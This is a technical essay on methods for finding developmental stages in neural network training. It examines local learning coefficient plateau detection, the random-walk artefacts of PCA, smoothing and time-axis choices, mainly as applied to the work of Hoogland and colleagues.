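The slope of the learning coefficient curve must pass through zero when the curve switches between rising and falling, but it may only dip towards zero between two rises. A dip to within the set tolerance of zero counts as a plateau only if the slope is also closer to zero than at neighbouring checkpoints. Otherwise, a single slow stretch could produce several boundaries.

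Hoogland and colleagues report that the result is sensitive to four choices: the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to take the slope against time or log time, and the tolerance. Once a researcher has fixed these, the procedure requires no further judgement. But the researcher could still choose the settings after seeing which stages they produce, so the procedure is most convincing when applied unchanged to new runs.

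### Ten stages in two small models

Hoogland and colleagues' main language model is a transformer with two layers and about 3.4 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps and mostly analysed checkpoints 100 steps apart. Their other model, a transformer with 51,717 parameters, learned linear regression. Given a few input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, it had to predict the output for a new input. They trained this model for 500,000 steps and estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints.

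The procedure found five stages in each model. LM stands for the language model and LR for the regression model.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
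| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 |

Four of the eight boundaries are turning points, where the LLC curve switches between rising and falling. The other four, at steps 900 and 17,000 in the language model and steps 1,000 and 126,000 in the regression model, each separate two changes in the same direction, so they depend on the tolerance. When Hoogland and colleagues relaxed the tolerance for the regression model, they found additional candidate boundaries at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, which increased the number of stages from five to nine.

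Most of the original stages coincided with new abilities or internal structures, but Hoogland and colleagues found no significant changes of this kind in LM5 or LR5. They also trained a one-layer language model, in which the estimated LLC fell between steps 400 and 900. This drop created an early boundary that the two-layer model lacked, and they did not look closely into why.

### Are the changes larger than the sampling error?

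For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues repeated the LLC estimates with different sampler seeds. The standard deviation between repeats, averaged over training, was 4.2. If two estimates have independent errors of this size, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 5.9.

The rise in LR2 is 25 times as large as this, the fall in LR4 about 7 times, and the rise in LR1 3.6 times, so all three are clearly more than sampling error. The fall in LR3 is only about twice as large, but the stage contains at least 17 checkpoints, and a steady fall across all of them would be better evidence than a comparison of its two ends. The rise in LR5 is 0.6 times as large, so the true change could easily be zero. These ratios are rough because the error may vary during training and smoothing reduces it.

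The figure of 4.2 can't be used for the language model, which has a different architecture, loss and sampler settings. The changes in LM1, LM2 and LM4 are large compared with the rest of the curve. The fall of 1.57 in LM3 most needs an error estimate, because two of the four boundaries depend on it. If the curve had kept rising through LM3, there would be no turning point at step 6,500 or 8,500.

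For the fall of 1.57 in the estimate to be at least twice its standard error, the smoothed curve would need a standard error of at most about 0.56 at each end of the stage. The estimate is the gap between the sampled losses and the starting loss, multiplied by nβ, so this fall corresponds to a change of just 0.07 in that gap.

The smoothness of the published curve is an unreliable guide to its error. Hoogland and colleagues reset the sampler to the same random seed at every checkpoint, so chains at different checkpoints get the same batches and random noise. They found that this smooths the curve without affecting its overall shape. But an unlucky draw of batches or noise will probably have similar effects on neighbouring checkpoints, and the resulting error would look like a gentle bend instead of jitter. Noise that similarly persists from one measurement to the next misled researchers studying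 the North Pacific.

### How many plateaus does noise produce?

Suppose the true LLC is constant and each estimate has independent noise. After smoothing, the curve wanders gently around its average. The engineer Stephen Rice worked out in the 1940s how often a random curve like this turns. The average number of turning points per unit of time is

(1/π) × (standard deviation of the second derivative) / (standard deviation of the slope)

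If the smoothing uses Gaussian weights of width s, noise alone produces turning points at a rate of about 0.39/s, or one for every 2.6 widths. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the noise, so running more chains makes the false rises and falls shallower but doesn't reduce their number. Doubling the smoothing width halves their number.

Steps 100 to 50,000, for example, cover 6.2 units of natural-log time. This calculation assumes that the noise is independent and evenly spread on this axis, and that Gaussian weights approximate the Gaussian process reasonably well. A smoothing width of 0.3, or a 35% change in the step number, then gives about eight turning points when the underlying curve is flat. A width of 0.6 gives about four, the number of boundaries Hoogland and colleagues found in the language model. The number of boundaries alone is therefore not evidence of stages.

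A trend makes false turning points rarer, because the noise has to overcome it before the curve can turn. If the trend has a steady slope of m, it multiplies the expected number by

exp(−m²/(2v))

where v is the variance of the slope that comes from noise. For Gaussian smoothing, v is the variance of the smoothed noise divided by 2s². The size of the noise now matters a great deal.

The language model's LLC rose by about 30 between steps 900 and 17,000, or about 10 per unit of log time. LM3 lasts only 0.27 units, so the smoothing must be fairly narrow to reveal it. If the smoothing width is 0.1 and the true curve rose steadily through the whole period, an error of 0.8 in the smoothed curve would produce an average of 2.4 turning points. Each false dip needs two, one where the curve starts to fall and one where it starts to rise again, so there would be about 1.2 false dips per run. With an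 error of 0.4, there would be one false dip in about 90 runs.

LM5 gives a rough check on which error is closer to the truth. The LLC rises by only 1.6 per unit of log time in this stage, so noise can easily reverse it. With the same smoothing, an error of 0.4 should produce 3.6 false turning points in LM5 alone. Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model with five seeds, and LM5 split further in three of the five runs. An average of about one extra turning point per run would fit an error of about 0.15. Noise this small would almost never reverse a rise of 10 per unit of log time.

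The fall in LM3 is therefore unlikely to be random sampling error, especially since Hoogland and colleagues describe the noise as high late in training. However, the estimate of 0.15 is rough, because it depends on the assumed smoothing width and because reusing random seeds makes errors vary more slowly than the formula assumes. Noise would produce boundaries like the extra splits in LM5, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from those splits.

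### What repetition across seeds rules out

Defenders of the stages can reasonably argue that noise would not produce turning points in the same places every time. All five language-model runs had stages LM1 to LM4, and all five regression runs had LR1 to LR5, even though the runs differed in their starting parameters and the order of their training batches.

The reply is strong for LM3. Even with the larger error of 0.8, which gives 1.2 false dips per run, noise would produce a dip between steps 5,800 and 9,500 in only about 18% of runs. The chance of this happening in all four further runs is about 0.1%. Repetition is therefore much better evidence against random noise than against a smooth curve that a method always cuts in the same places.

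The reply is less convincing where the true curve flattens, because noise creates more turning points there. With a smoothing width of 0.1 and an error of 0.4, false turning points are about 400 times as common where the slope is 2 as where it is 10. If the LLC slows down at the same step in every run, noise will tend to create a plateau near that step in every run. The boundaries at step 17,000 in the language model and step 320,000 in the regression model both come where the curve goes from steep to nearly flat. Their repetition is good evidence that the LLC slows down there, but it doesn't show that the LLC pauses and then starts a new change.

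Repetition also can't rule out systematic bias. If the gradient grows and shrinks at similar times in every run, the sampler's drift will bend the curve at similar times too. The same is true of changes in steepness. For LM3, bias is now a more plausible alternative than noise. Researchers could test for it by measuring the gradient at each checkpoint and repeating the analysis with several values of γ. If the fall disappeared when γ changed, the estimator would probably have produced it.

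Repeating the estimates with fresh sampler seeds would show how much random error remains. A researcher could estimate the whole curve ten times, apply the procedure to each version, and report how often each boundary reappears. This need not take much compute. For their additional language-model runs, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains, which cut the time to about two hours per run on Google's TPUs.

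### Later work on the LLC

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use the local learning coefficient (LLC) without looking for plateaus. They trained transformers on regression problems generated from a fixed set of hidden rules. A network can memorise the set, or it can learn ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first moved towards ridge regression and later shifted from it to memorisation.

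The free-energy formula predicts this order if memorisation has a lower loss and a higher LLC. Carroll and colleagues checked this by estimating the LLC of fully trained networks. The LLC of the memorising networks increased with the number of rules and overtook ridge regression's around the point where the temporary phase began to appear. Above 32 rules it unexpectedly stopped increasing, which may mean that these networks had not memorised the rules completely.

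This supports a trade-off between loss and LLC better than it supports the plateau method. Fully trained networks are probably closer to local minima than checkpoints from the middle of training, and comparing them doesn't require deciding where a noisy curve is flat. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions that guide training may differ from the ones where it ends. The Bayesian argument also predicts that every network will eventually switch to memorisation, but with 362 or more rules the networks never did.

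*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the LLC to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. It measures performance by regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, and justifies treating estimates made near any local minimum as approximations of the true LLC. Estimates made between minima still lack this justification.

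*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) deals with the sampler, specifically with errors in measuring the loss. It first tests two toy losses, u² and u²v², with a known amount of added noise. The sampler uses exact gradients in these tests, so any remaining error can't come from random batches. The paper then turns to the harder conditions that plateau detection has to handle, where networks are in the middle of training and the sampler is not in equilibrium.

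*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) chose sampler settings that gave the right LLC for a deep linear network. This is a sensible starting point, but those settings may not suit a transformer, or may suit it only during part of training. Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that work at the end of training can give divergent estimates earlier, so they also checked some earlier checkpoints.

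For its sweep across training, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) calibrated the sampler on single attention heads (small parts of a transformer) at checkpoint 2,000, then scaled the settings by hand for larger parts. Its averages include the burn-in, the early steps in which the sampler is still moving away from its starting point. For the full model, the burn-in is 150 of the 210 steps. If the sampler settles faster at some checkpoints than at others, the average can change even when the local learning coefficient doesn't.

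*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the same kind of sampler to measure a related quantity. The researchers looked for settings that were stable at every checkpoint and inspected the sampler's losses at each one. This guards against diverging estimates, but gradients or steepness can still bias a stable sampler. The paper leaves to future work how robust its selection process is and how best to tune these settings.

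## Why does PCA show turning points even in a random walk?

A random walk is a path in which every step goes in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles to one another, so all such walks have nearly the same shape. In PCA, that shape appears as smooth waves that turn at fixed fractions of the run. A turning point alone is therefore weak evidence of a stage. It is better evidence if it stays at the same training step when researchers cut the run short, and if several components turn there together.

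### From checkpoints to a curve

In the first version of their study, Hoogland and colleagues used PCA alongside the LLC. For the language model, they picked 10,000 output tokens, each from a different text, and recorded the network's raw score for each token at every checkpoint. Each checkpoint is therefore a point in a 10,000-dimensional space.

The first component is the direction in which these points spread out most, and a checkpoint's score is its position along that direction. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. Hoogland and colleagues kept three components, smoothed the scores, and plotted them for each pair of components, which gives three two-dimensional plots.

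A small example shows how PCA can produce a turning point. Suppose a network has three outputs, and its four checkpoints are (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). A different output rises by 1 at each move, so every move is the same size. The scores on the first component fall steadily, from 0.85 to 0.35, −0.35 and −0.85. The scores on the second are 0.35, −0.35, −0.35 and 0.35. Plotting the second set of scores against the first gives a U with its bottom halfway through the run, although the middle move was no different from the other two.

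The second component has to reverse direction because PCA makes the scores on different components uncorrelated. The first component captures the steady trend from start to finish. If the second also rose or fell steadily, the two would be correlated.

### Circles, cusps and forms

Hoogland and colleagues looked for two features in their plots. One is a cusp, a sharp point where the path stops and restarts, often in a very different direction. The other is a vertex, which they found with osculating circles. The osculating circle is the circle that best fits a curve at a given point. If a car followed the curve and the driver locked the steering wheel at that point, the car would drive round this circle. At a vertex, the driver has momentarily stopped turning the wheel, so neighbouring points have almost the same circle and the path seems to orbit a fixed centre. The tip of a parabola is a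 vertex, and for the curve y = 1 − x² the circle there has a radius of 1/2.

A vertex in a single plot could easily be an accident of smoothing, so Hoogland and colleagues did not interpret features that appeared in only one plot. They looked for "forms", which are times when all three plots have a vertex or a cusp and the centres of the circles (or the cusps themselves) are projections of the same point in three dimensions. They found forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700 in the language model, and at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900 in the regression model. They used these forms to support boundaries they had already found with the LLC.

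The proposed explanation of forms is that a network may learn a rule of thumb, represented by the centre of the orbit, before it learns the full task. The network's outputs approach this centre quickly, then stay at a nearly constant distance from it while the network learns other things. The loss can keep falling throughout, so this kind of milestone wouldn't need a plateau.

To interpret the form at step 7,000, they looked at which tokens the centre gives extreme scores to. High scores mostly went to tokens followed by a new word, and low scores to tokens in the middle of a word. They summarised the rule as keeping words short. For the form at step 17,700, the extreme scores often involved repeated text, where the network can predict the next token by copying what followed the same token earlier.

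The content of the earlier form reveals little about step 7,000 itself. Its centre has coordinates of 99, −5 and 14 on the three components, so about 98% of its squared length lies along the first. That component describes the main direction of change over the whole run, and Hoogland and colleagues note how similar the form is to it. The later form, with coordinates of −21, 33 and 30, mixes all three components, and the repeated-text pattern distinguishes it from the second.

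### Why every random walk looks the same

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives what PCA does to a path with no stages. The path is a random walk that starts at zero and adds an independent random step each time.

In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.01, so the steps are nearly at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then the sum of the squared lengths of the steps between them. If the steps have equal length, points 50 steps apart are √50 step lengths apart anywhere in the walk. These distances determine the shape of the path, so two random walks differ only by a rotation, which doesn't change the PCA projection.

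To find the shape, let u(t) be the pattern of scores on one component at step t. Because the steps are at right angles, the patterns are the solutions of

2u(t) − u(t−1) − u(t+1) = μ u(t)

The left side measures how far a score lies from the average of its two neighbours. The equation requires this to be proportional to the score itself, and waves have that property. The conditions at the two ends allow only waves that fit a whole number of half-cycles into the run. For a walk of n steps, component k therefore follows

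cos(πkt/n)

The variance of each component is proportional to 1/μ. In a long walk, μ is very close to π²k²/n², so the variance falls off as 1/k². Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, component k has a share of

6/(π²k²)

The first component accounts for about 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. The first dozen together account for about 95%, however many thousand dimensions the walk has.

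The wave for component k turns k − 1 times, at equal intervals. The second component turns halfway through the run, and the third turns at one third and two thirds. Plotting the first two components against each other gives a parabola with its vertex at the midpoint of the run. Plotting the second against the third gives a fish-shaped loop. Both are Lissajous curves, meaning that each coordinate follows a wave.

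Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the PCA scores usually differed from the predicted waves by less than the thickness of the plotted line. The result doesn't depend on the distribution of the steps, as long as they average zero, have finite variance and spread over many more directions than there are steps. A network's outputs may not spread over enough directions, because many of them move together.

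### Phantom waves in smooth data

PCA can also produce misleading waves in recordings of brain activity, as Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, explain that PCA produces oscillating components whenever data change smoothly over time or space, even if nothing in the data oscillates. PCA finds the patterns that account for the most variance, and in smooth data these are slow waves. Because smooth change is so common, very different datasets can have similar components.

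Small differences in timing have the same effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron produces the same bell-shaped signal, but at slightly different times. For a small delay τ, the signal z(t + τ) is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the signal's rate of change. PCA therefore splits this one signal into two components, one shaped like the signal and the other like its rate of change.

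The same thing could happen in training. If thousands of outputs improve along the same S-shaped curve, some a little earlier than others, the first component will follow that curve. The second will follow the curve's slope, which rises to a peak and falls again. The turning point then comes where improvement is fastest, which is a real feature of the run but is the middle of a single change. A researcher who treated it as a boundary between stages would split that change into two.

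### Drift, pull and uneven pace

Training is not a pure random walk, because the loss pushes the network in particular directions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein consider a random walk with constant drift, where every step includes the same small push. Over a long run, the first component aligns with the drift, but the turning points remain. A short calculation shows that the second component still turns exactly halfway through, because its wave is symmetrical about the midpoint and so is uncorrelated with a steady trend.

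They also consider a walk in a quadratic potential, a bowl-shaped landscape that pulls the path back towards its lowest point. Each step removes a fraction α of the distance to that point and adds random noise. At first the path behaves like an ordinary random walk. If α is small, the pull balances the noise after roughly 1/(2α) steps. In a high-dimensional space, the path then wanders over a sphere around the lowest point and practically never returns to it.

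The waves still appear when the pull is weak. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the plots for α = 0.0001 were almost identical to those of a random walk. They began to differ visibly at α = 0.001 and were unrecognisable at α = 0.1. In a real landscape, some directions are steep and others nearly flat. The flat directions come to dominate the PCA, so the path can look like a random walk even if only a small proportion of directions are flat.

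To compare these walks with real training, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier, over 150,000 steps. In the middle of training, the path of the parameters strongly resembled a random walk, except that the first component explained a larger share of the variance, as it would in a random walk with drift. Over all of training, the path looked more like a random walk whose steps shrink exponentially.

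The turning points move if the steps shrink during the run. For walks with independent steps of varying length, a short calculation gives the new positions. The run can be pictured as a string that is fixed at both ends and heavier where the squared step length is greater. In the string's simplest pattern of vibration, the whole string swings together. In the next, two parts swing in opposite directions around one still point, and each later pattern has one more still point. Component k turns at the still points of pattern k.

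The number of turning points therefore stays the same however uneven the pace is. The first component never turns, the second turns once, and the third turns twice. Their positions do change, because adding weight to part of the string moves the still points towards it. For example, if the squared step length falls in proportion to 1/t, the second component turns 30% of the way through the run, and the third turns at 14% and 48%. In a run of 50,000 steps, those points fall at about steps 14,900, 7,100 and 23,800. These positions resemble the timing of early developmental events much more than halves and thirds do, even though the walk slows down smoothly and has no stages.

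### What the variance shares show

The share of variance in each component can also be compared with the null model. The values for the walks in this table were calculated assuming evenly spaced checkpoints and far more dimensions than steps. The walk with a jump has steps of equal length except for the jump, which comes 20% of the way through and is as long as the net distance covered by all the other steps.

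| Path | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with equal steps | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Random walk slowing as 1/t | 54% | 16% | 8% |
| Random walk with one jump | 69% | 17% | 5% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% |

The language model's principal components explain very close to the same shares of variance as those of the walks without stages. If 8% of the variance in a walk with equal steps were noise uncorrelated between checkpoints, the first three components would explain 56%, 14% and 6%. The language model's path looks low-dimensional, but this is no evidence of stages, since a random walk looks just as low-dimensional.

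The match doesn't show that the language model was changing at random, or that it had no stages. ResNet-50 reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it was learning even though its path resembled a random walk. The random walk with an obvious, sudden jump also has shares similar to those of a walk without one, so the shares can miss such an event.

A random walk with steady drift fits the regression model less well. Drift could raise the first component's share of the variance to 65%, but the second component would then have about 13.5%, and in the regression model it has only 8%. Something other than equal random steps and steady drift must have shaped this path. It could be stages, but it could also be an uneven pace or a gradual change of direction.

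In the same study, Hoogland and colleagues also applied PCA to a language model's positional embeddings, the lists of numbers it learns to represent each of 1,024 positions in the text. This time they applied it across positions instead of checkpoints. As training progressed, the plots turned into Lissajous curves, as they would if the embeddings formed a random walk from one position to the next. But by step 6,400 the first component held 94.2% of the variance, far more than the 61% expected for a random walk. They concluded that the embeddings lay roughly along a line, possibly a curved one, which would make it easier for the network to find the most recent tokens.

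The first principal component would also explain 94% of the variance in a random walk with drift, if the drift carried the walk about 3.4 times as far as its random steps did. This doesn't undermine their conclusion, because a walk with that much drift is nearly a line. It matters more for training runs, because smooth learning without stages would look like steady drift. A large share of variance on the first component can therefore rule out a pure random walk, but it can't show that a run had stages.

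### How well do the forms hold up?

Hoogland and colleagues write that Lissajous curves in the PCA of a training run "should therefore be understood as the null hypothesis", and that a turning point alone does not show that something important happened at that time. They also warn against dismissing a plot because it contains such curves. Waves may come from only some stages, which can dominate the plot because they account for so much of the variance.

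As a remedy, they plotted each score against time, for the models and for simulated Brownian motion, a random walk with 10,000 dimensions and 5,000 steps. The simulated scores followed waves from beginning to end, while many of the models' scores did so only during parts of training. This difference is good evidence against a random walk with equal steps, but weaker evidence against one that slows down, because slowing squeezes the waves together early in the run and stretches them out later.

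They also tested the forms with equations. If a form has coordinates q₁, q₂ and q₃, at the time of the form each score must either be stationary (momentarily neither rising nor falling) or equal the matching coordinate. Of the six comparisons they made for scores that were not stationary, two matched exactly, at 45 and 33. The others were 64 against 61, 68 against 63, 109 against 99, and −31 against −21.

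A random walk can pass this test too. Halfway through a walk with equal steps, the second score is stationary, and both plots that include it have a vertex. The centres of both circles lie at zero on every component. The first and third scores are also zero at that moment, so they exactly match the centres' coordinates on those components. The walk still does not qualify as a form, because the plot of the first component against the third passes straight through the origin without a vertex or a cusp. But the other two plots agree automatically, because both include the second score.

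The full set of equations is stricter than the part Hoogland and colleagues checked. If a score equals its coordinate, the next equation requires the score to be stationary as well. A perfect form would therefore need all three scores to be stationary at once, with the path stopped in all three dimensions. They report no such stop, so their forms can only be approximate.

The study also uses a looser definition, which has the opposite problem. It requires only that the path stay unusually close to a sphere around the form, so that a graph of the path's distance from the centre has a very flat bottom. In a two-dimensional plot, a vertex is special because the circle there meets four conditions with only three adjustable numbers (two for its centre and one for its radius). A sphere has four adjustable numbers, so one that meets four conditions exists at almost every point on a path in three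 dimensions. The flat-bottomed graphs in the study are some evidence because the centres came from the two-dimensional plots, but a flat bottom alone doesn't show that a time is special.

There is better evidence for the forms in which scores turn together. In a walk that slows smoothly, the turning points of the second and third components stay well apart. In the language model, Hoogland and colleagues' use of their test implies that both scores were stationary near step 7,000. A burst of change brings turning points together, just as a heavy bead on a vibrating string draws the still points of several vibration patterns towards itself. With the jump in the table, the second component turns at 27% of the run and the third at 22%. If the squared length of the jump is five times as great, they turn at 21% and 20%.

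The regression model differs even more from the null model. The same reasoning implies that its first component was stationary near steps 34,500 and 168,900. The first component of a random walk with independent steps has no turning points, whatever the walk's pace, so the regression model's outputs probably moved a long way in one direction and then stopped or came back.

It is less clear whether this movement mattered to the task. The regression model produces 80 numbers for each input sequence, but the loss depends on only eight of them. Hoogland and colleagues included all 80 in the PCA, so nine tenths of the outputs they analyzed were not trained directly. Repeating the analysis with only the trained outputs would show whether the reversals are part of what the network was learning.

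### Do real stages attract turning points?

One argument for trusting PCA, though a conjecture for trained networks, is that its turning points may line up with real stages when there are any. On this view, the first component tracks how far the network has developed instead of how many steps it has taken. The second component then turns halfway through development, even if that is far from halfway through the run.

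The string gives it some support, since a burst of change at 20% of the run moves the second component's turning point from 50% to 27%. But any concentration of movement has this effect, including the rapid early progress of almost every training run, so an early turning point may show only that the network changed faster at the beginning. By the same argument, the turning point seems to mark the middle of development, which need not be a boundary between stages.

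### Cutting the run short

Researchers can help separate turning points caused by events in the network from those caused by the run's length by discarding the last part of the run and repeating the PCA. They then check whether the turning points appear at the same steps. The timing of an event at step 7,000 doesn't depend on whether training stops at step 30,000 or 50,000, but the turning points of a random walk with equal steps depend only on where the run ends and move in proportion to its length.

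The table shows where the second component's turning point falls in five calculated walks, before and after discarding the last 40% of each run. All positions are percentages of the original run. In the walk that slows exponentially, the squared step length falls by 63% during each tenth of the run. Both jumps occur at 20%.

| Walk | Full run | First 60% only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 50% | 30% |
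| Slowing as 1/t | 30% | 18% |
| Slowing exponentially | 15% | 13% |
| Jump as long as the rest of the walk | 27% | 21% |
| Jump with five times that squared length | 21% | 20% |

A turning point that moves by the full 40%, as in the first two rows, gives no reason to think an event occurred. One that hardly moves deserves more attention, but it may still be an artefact. The walk that slows exponentially has no stages, yet its turning point shifts by only about a tenth, less than that of the walk with the smaller jump. This walk has a natural time scale, so cutting off the final part, where it barely moves, changes little. The same could happen with real networks, since ResNet-50's path looked like a walk with exponentially shrinking steps. A moderate shift is also hard to interpret, because a real event may be too small to keep the turning point from moving.

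Checking whether the components turn together helps with both problems. In the walk that slows exponentially, the third component turns at 8% and 23% of the run, while the second turns at 15%. With the larger jump, the two components turn within about one percentage point of each other. A researcher can also look for a burst without PCA by measuring how far the outputs move between consecutive checkpoints. A sudden event should produce a spike in this distance, while smooth slowing should not.

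The test requires no further training, because Hoogland and colleagues saved the language model every 10 steps. They could repeat the PCA on the first 30,000 steps, then on the first 20,000. If the walk that slows as 1/t described the training well, the third component's first turning point would move from about step 7,100 to step 4,300, then to step 2,800. If the second and third components' turning points both stayed near step 7,000 instead, it would be hard to attribute them to the length of the run.

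## How far do smoothing, checkpoint spacing and the time axis move the boundaries?

Researchers can add, remove or move boundaries without changing the network. Smoothing can change how many boundaries a method returns. Wide gaps between checkpoints hide short events and make gradual bends look sharp. Switching from ordinary time to log time leaves every reversal of a curve at the same step, but it can create or remove a plateau in a curve that only rises or only falls. Four of the eight boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues found with the local learning coefficient (LLC) are reversals and would remain after a change of time axis, but the other four might not.

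### What smoothing adds and removes

Averaging consecutive values of random noise produces waves, which statisticians call the Slutsky–Yule effect. Suppose each value in a series of independent, normally distributed noise is replaced with the average of ten consecutive values. Neighbouring averages share nine of their ten values, so the series stays above its mean for a while and then below it. The raw noise crosses its mean every two points on average, but the averaged series crosses only about every seven. A second round of averaging removes most of the remaining jaggedness and leaves smooth waves with a peak or trough about every six points. A wider window produces longer waves from the same data.

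Smoothing adds boundaries in change-point detection. Ten-point averaging reduces the variance of individual values tenfold, but the average of a long stretch varies as much as before. A method that estimates the noise from the scatter of the smoothed values therefore overstates the evidence for a boundary about tenfold. Smoothing also turns a sudden jump into a short ramp, which a method that fits flat segments may split into several steps. Running these methods on the raw measurements is safer.

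Smoothing removes boundaries that plateau detection would otherwise find. Gaussian smoothing replaces each value with an average of nearby values, weighted by a bell curve. As the bell curve widens, a peak and the trough beside it move towards each other until they meet and disappear, and no new turning points form.

This could easily happen to LM3, the language-model stage in which the LLC briefly falls. Suppose the LLC changes at its average rate within each of LM2, LM3 and LM4. Extra Gaussian smoothing with a width of 0.14 in log time (about a 15% change in step number) would remove the peak at step 6,500 and the trough at step 8,500. With slightly wider smoothing, the procedure might find a single plateau near step 7,400, if the tolerance allowed it. With still wider smoothing, it would find none, and the run would have three stages instead of five.

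Smoothing also shifts the boundaries it doesn't remove. If a curve rises to a sharp peak three times as fast as it falls afterwards, smoothing moves the peak later by about two thirds of the smoothing width. For a peak at step 40,000 and a width of 0.1 in log time, the shift is about 2,800 steps.

In PCA plots, smoothing hardly affects the broad waves of a random walk, but it can change the shape of small features completely. Take the curve x = t², y = t³ − 3t, which crosses itself and forms a loop. Gaussian smoothing with width s turns it into

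x = t² + s², y = t³ + 3(s² − 1)t

The loop shrinks as the width s grows and becomes a cusp at exactly s = 1. For any larger s, the curve has a smooth bend.

The bend has a vertex at t = 0 for every width above 1, so its timing is stable, but the circle that fits the curve there grows with the width. Its radius at width s is 9(s² − 1)²/2, which is about 0.9 at s = 1.2, 7 at s = 1.5 and 40 at s = 2. This matters because, in the first version of the study, Hoogland and colleagues interpreted the language model's two "forms" from the positions of their centres.

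### Could smoothing have produced the forms?

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the PCA scores with a Gaussian kernel. For the language model, the kernel's width rose from 50 at the start to 160 at step 30,000. For the regression model, it rose from 15 in the first stage to 60 halfway through the second stage. They give no units, but the widths are probably counted in checkpoints, because the regression checkpoints were 100 steps apart and a kernel 15 steps wide would have done almost no smoothing.

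If so, the smoothing near the start of the regression run had a width of at least 1,500 steps. The earliest form, at step 2,500, has little support because its "range of influence", from step 1,800 to step 2,600, is only about half that width. The kernel also extends past the start of the run, where there is nothing to average. The language model's form at step 7,000 has more support. If the PCA used every saved checkpoint, 10 steps apart, and the width grew steadily, the width there was about 760 steps. The form's range of influence, from step 6,500 to step 10,000, is more than four times as long.

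Hoogland and colleagues anticipated the objection that smoothing might have produced their vertices and cusps. They replied that they identify a form only when features appear in all three plots at once, which smoothing would be unlikely to cause. They also pointed out that their graphs of the distance to each form use the unsmoothed path.

The first part of this reply is weaker than it sounds, because the three plots show only three component scores, and any two of the plots contain all three. The scores also come from the same checkpoints and are smoothed in the same way. If something disturbed the network at one checkpoint, all three scores could jump together, and smoothing would spread the jumps into bumps that peak at the same time. If the bumps were large enough, the path would move out along a line and back, reversing sharply in every plot. The reversals would all be projections of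 one point, so the disturbance would count as a form.

However, with a kernel 76 checkpoints wide, a single bad checkpoint would reverse the path only if its displacement were about 24,000 times the steady change from one checkpoint to the next. A longer disturbance could reverse the path with a much smaller displacement, but then the network's outputs really would have moved away and come back. Smoothing therefore probably didn't create the language model's forms, although the agreement between plots is poor evidence for this.

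The centres are less secure because they come from the smoothed path, even though the distance graphs use the unsmoothed path to measure distance from them. Repeating the analysis with half and double the kernel width would show whether the centres move. If they moved far, the interpretations of the language model's forms would be in doubt, even if the timing of the forms stayed the same.

### Ordinary time and log time

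The slope of a curve y in log time is its slope in ordinary time multiplied by the step number:

dy/d(log t) = t × dy/dt

Since t is positive, the two slopes are zero at exactly the same steps. For a given smoothed curve, the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model and at steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model are therefore the same on both axes. (The smoothing itself may still differ. A width of 500 steps covers half of the time up to step 1,000 but only 1% of the time up to step 50,000.)

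Changing to log time can, however, create a near-plateau, where the slope dips towards zero without reaching it. The change multiplies the slope by t, which makes later slopes larger relative to earlier ones, so a slope that shrinks steadily in ordinary time can dip and recover in log time.

The language model's first boundary, at step 900, may depend on whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic. The LLC rises by an average of 29 per thousand steps in LM1, 4 in LM2, 1 in LM4 and 0.05 in LM5, so on a linear axis the boundary could be just one point in a long slowdown. On a log axis, LM2 and LM4 are about equally steep, with average rises of 11 and 12 per unit of log time. The regression model's boundary at step 126,000 is more likely to appear on both axes, because the LLC falls faster after it than before it on each.

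Change-point detection with flat segments uses the order of the measurements but not their times. PCA doesn't use the times either. The results of both still depend heavily on which checkpoints the researcher includes. With sloped segments, the choice of time axis also affects the fit, because a straight line in log time is a curve in ordinary time.

### A dip that appears only in log time

Suppose the loss, minus its floor, is the sum of two equal exponential decays:

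e^(−t/500) + e^(−t/10,000)

The first decay is 20 times as fast as the second. Both slow down from the first step, so in ordinary time the total slope shrinks steadily and has no minimum during the run.

In log time, each decay contributes xe^(−x) to the steepness, where x is the step number divided by that decay's time constant (500 or 10,000 here). This contribution rises from zero to a peak at x = 1, then falls. Two decays make two humps, with a dip between them if they are far enough apart.

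| Step | Fall per 1,000 steps | Fall per unit of log time | Fast decay remaining | Slow decay remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
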